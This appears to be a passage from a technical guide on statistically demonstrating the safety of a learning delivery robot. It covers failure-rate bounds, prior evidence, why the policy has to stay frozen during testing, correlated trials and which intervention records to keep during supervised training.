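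Robot experiments rarely have enough trials to support a strong claim about reliability. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an unusually large test in which a system called RL-100 succeeded in all 1,000 episodes across eight tasks. The 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is therefore 0.3%. If the episodes were evenly divided, each task had 125, and the bound for any one task is 2.4%.

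For the cart, 3,000 deliveries of five minutes each would take 250 hours, about seven times as long as supervising ten training runs with both rules and a person. Testing several carts at once would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of deliveries that somebody has to check.

If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials for the same bound. The team can't keep restarting the count until it gets a streak without failures, because even an unsafe cart will eventually produce one.

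Testing also depends on noticing failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the cart's monitors detect only 80% of failures, the team needs 3,750 trials without a detected failure instead of 3,000. Programs that judge success need checking too. Zhao, Jin and colleagues report that a classifier with up to 95% precision before training could still make many mistakes during training, so their operators corrected its labels throughout.

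### Using what the team already knows

Good evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues start with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below a design goal ε. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and they use the one that gives the least favourable result. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is then at least

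θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the confidence before testing and p is above ε. Unlike the 95% in the 3/n rule, this is a probability about the failure rate itself.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, a team with an initial confidence θ of 90% needs about 830 clean trials to reach 95% confidence. With a θ of 10%, it needs about 5,700, more than under the 3/n rule. The initial confidence therefore has to be based on evidence, such as the record of similar systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately from the learned part. For the cart, a well-tested shield could serve as that system.

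### Why the policy has to stay frozen

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that this kind of estimate assumes that the probability of failure is constant and that failures are independent. A learner that keeps training breaks the first assumption, because each update produces a different policy.

Suppose earlier versions of the cart's policy complete 2,900 clean trials, and then an update raises the failure rate to 2%. The next 100 trials still have a 13% chance of all being clean. If they are, the team would have 3,000 clean trials and would calculate an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, even though the current rate is twenty times higher. A learner can get worse by forgetting dangers it no longer encounters, as the Pong player did.

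Zhao, Salako and colleagues point out that a system's failure rate can fall on average even when some updates make it less safe, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

Evidence about an old version can still count towards a new one, but even small doubts about whether the new version is as good can add a lot of testing. In one example, a self-driving car with strong prior evidence needs 69 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If assessors are certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

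Trials may also not be independent. If the cart makes ten deliveries per shift and all ten always succeed or fail together, then 3,000 deliveries amount to only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyse cases where one failure changes the probability that the next run will fail.

The simplest solution is to use the frozen policy after the test and repeat the test after any retraining. If the cart has to keep learning, the rules should stay on and a person should return whenever its behaviour shifts. Saunders and colleagues similarly propose a series of oversight periods to collect new training data for the blocker.

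### What to record during training

| Record | Worrying pattern | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, with the reason for each | The rate stays well above zero, or jumps after an update | The learner isn't learning from corrections, or the update made it worse |
| Missed dangers | They rise while interventions fall | The supervisor is tired or trusts the learner too much |
| Needless blocks | One rule causes most of them, or they rise while reward stalls | The rule is too strict, or a sensor is faulty |
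| Rule changes | Each run needs as many as the last, or one rule keeps gaining exceptions | The rule uses the wrong condition, or only a person can recognize the danger |
| Human hours, by activity | Hours stay level while interventions fall | People are still watching everything, or are spending the time on rules |

The intervention rate should normally fall as the learner improves. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, the rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system. Averages make such trends easier to see but can hide changes. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), on training robots to handle objects, reports both a five-episode average and the figure for every episode, so that readers can check for slow drift.

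A falling intervention rate doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues describe how takeover counts for self-driving cars include unnecessary takeovers by nervous drivers and omit dangers that nobody noticed because they caused no harm. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, which lowers the count further. The reason for each intervention therefore matters. If the person stepped in only to teach the cart a faster route, the intervention is not evidence of danger.

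Missed dangers are the hardest to record. Under the plan with rules plus a person, nobody watches 180,000 of the cart's steps in each run. Reviewing a random 2% of them takes half an hour, but if all five missed dangers are among the unwatched steps, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample contains any. The cart could instead log every hard stop, contact and shifted load, and the person could spend the half hour reviewing those moments.
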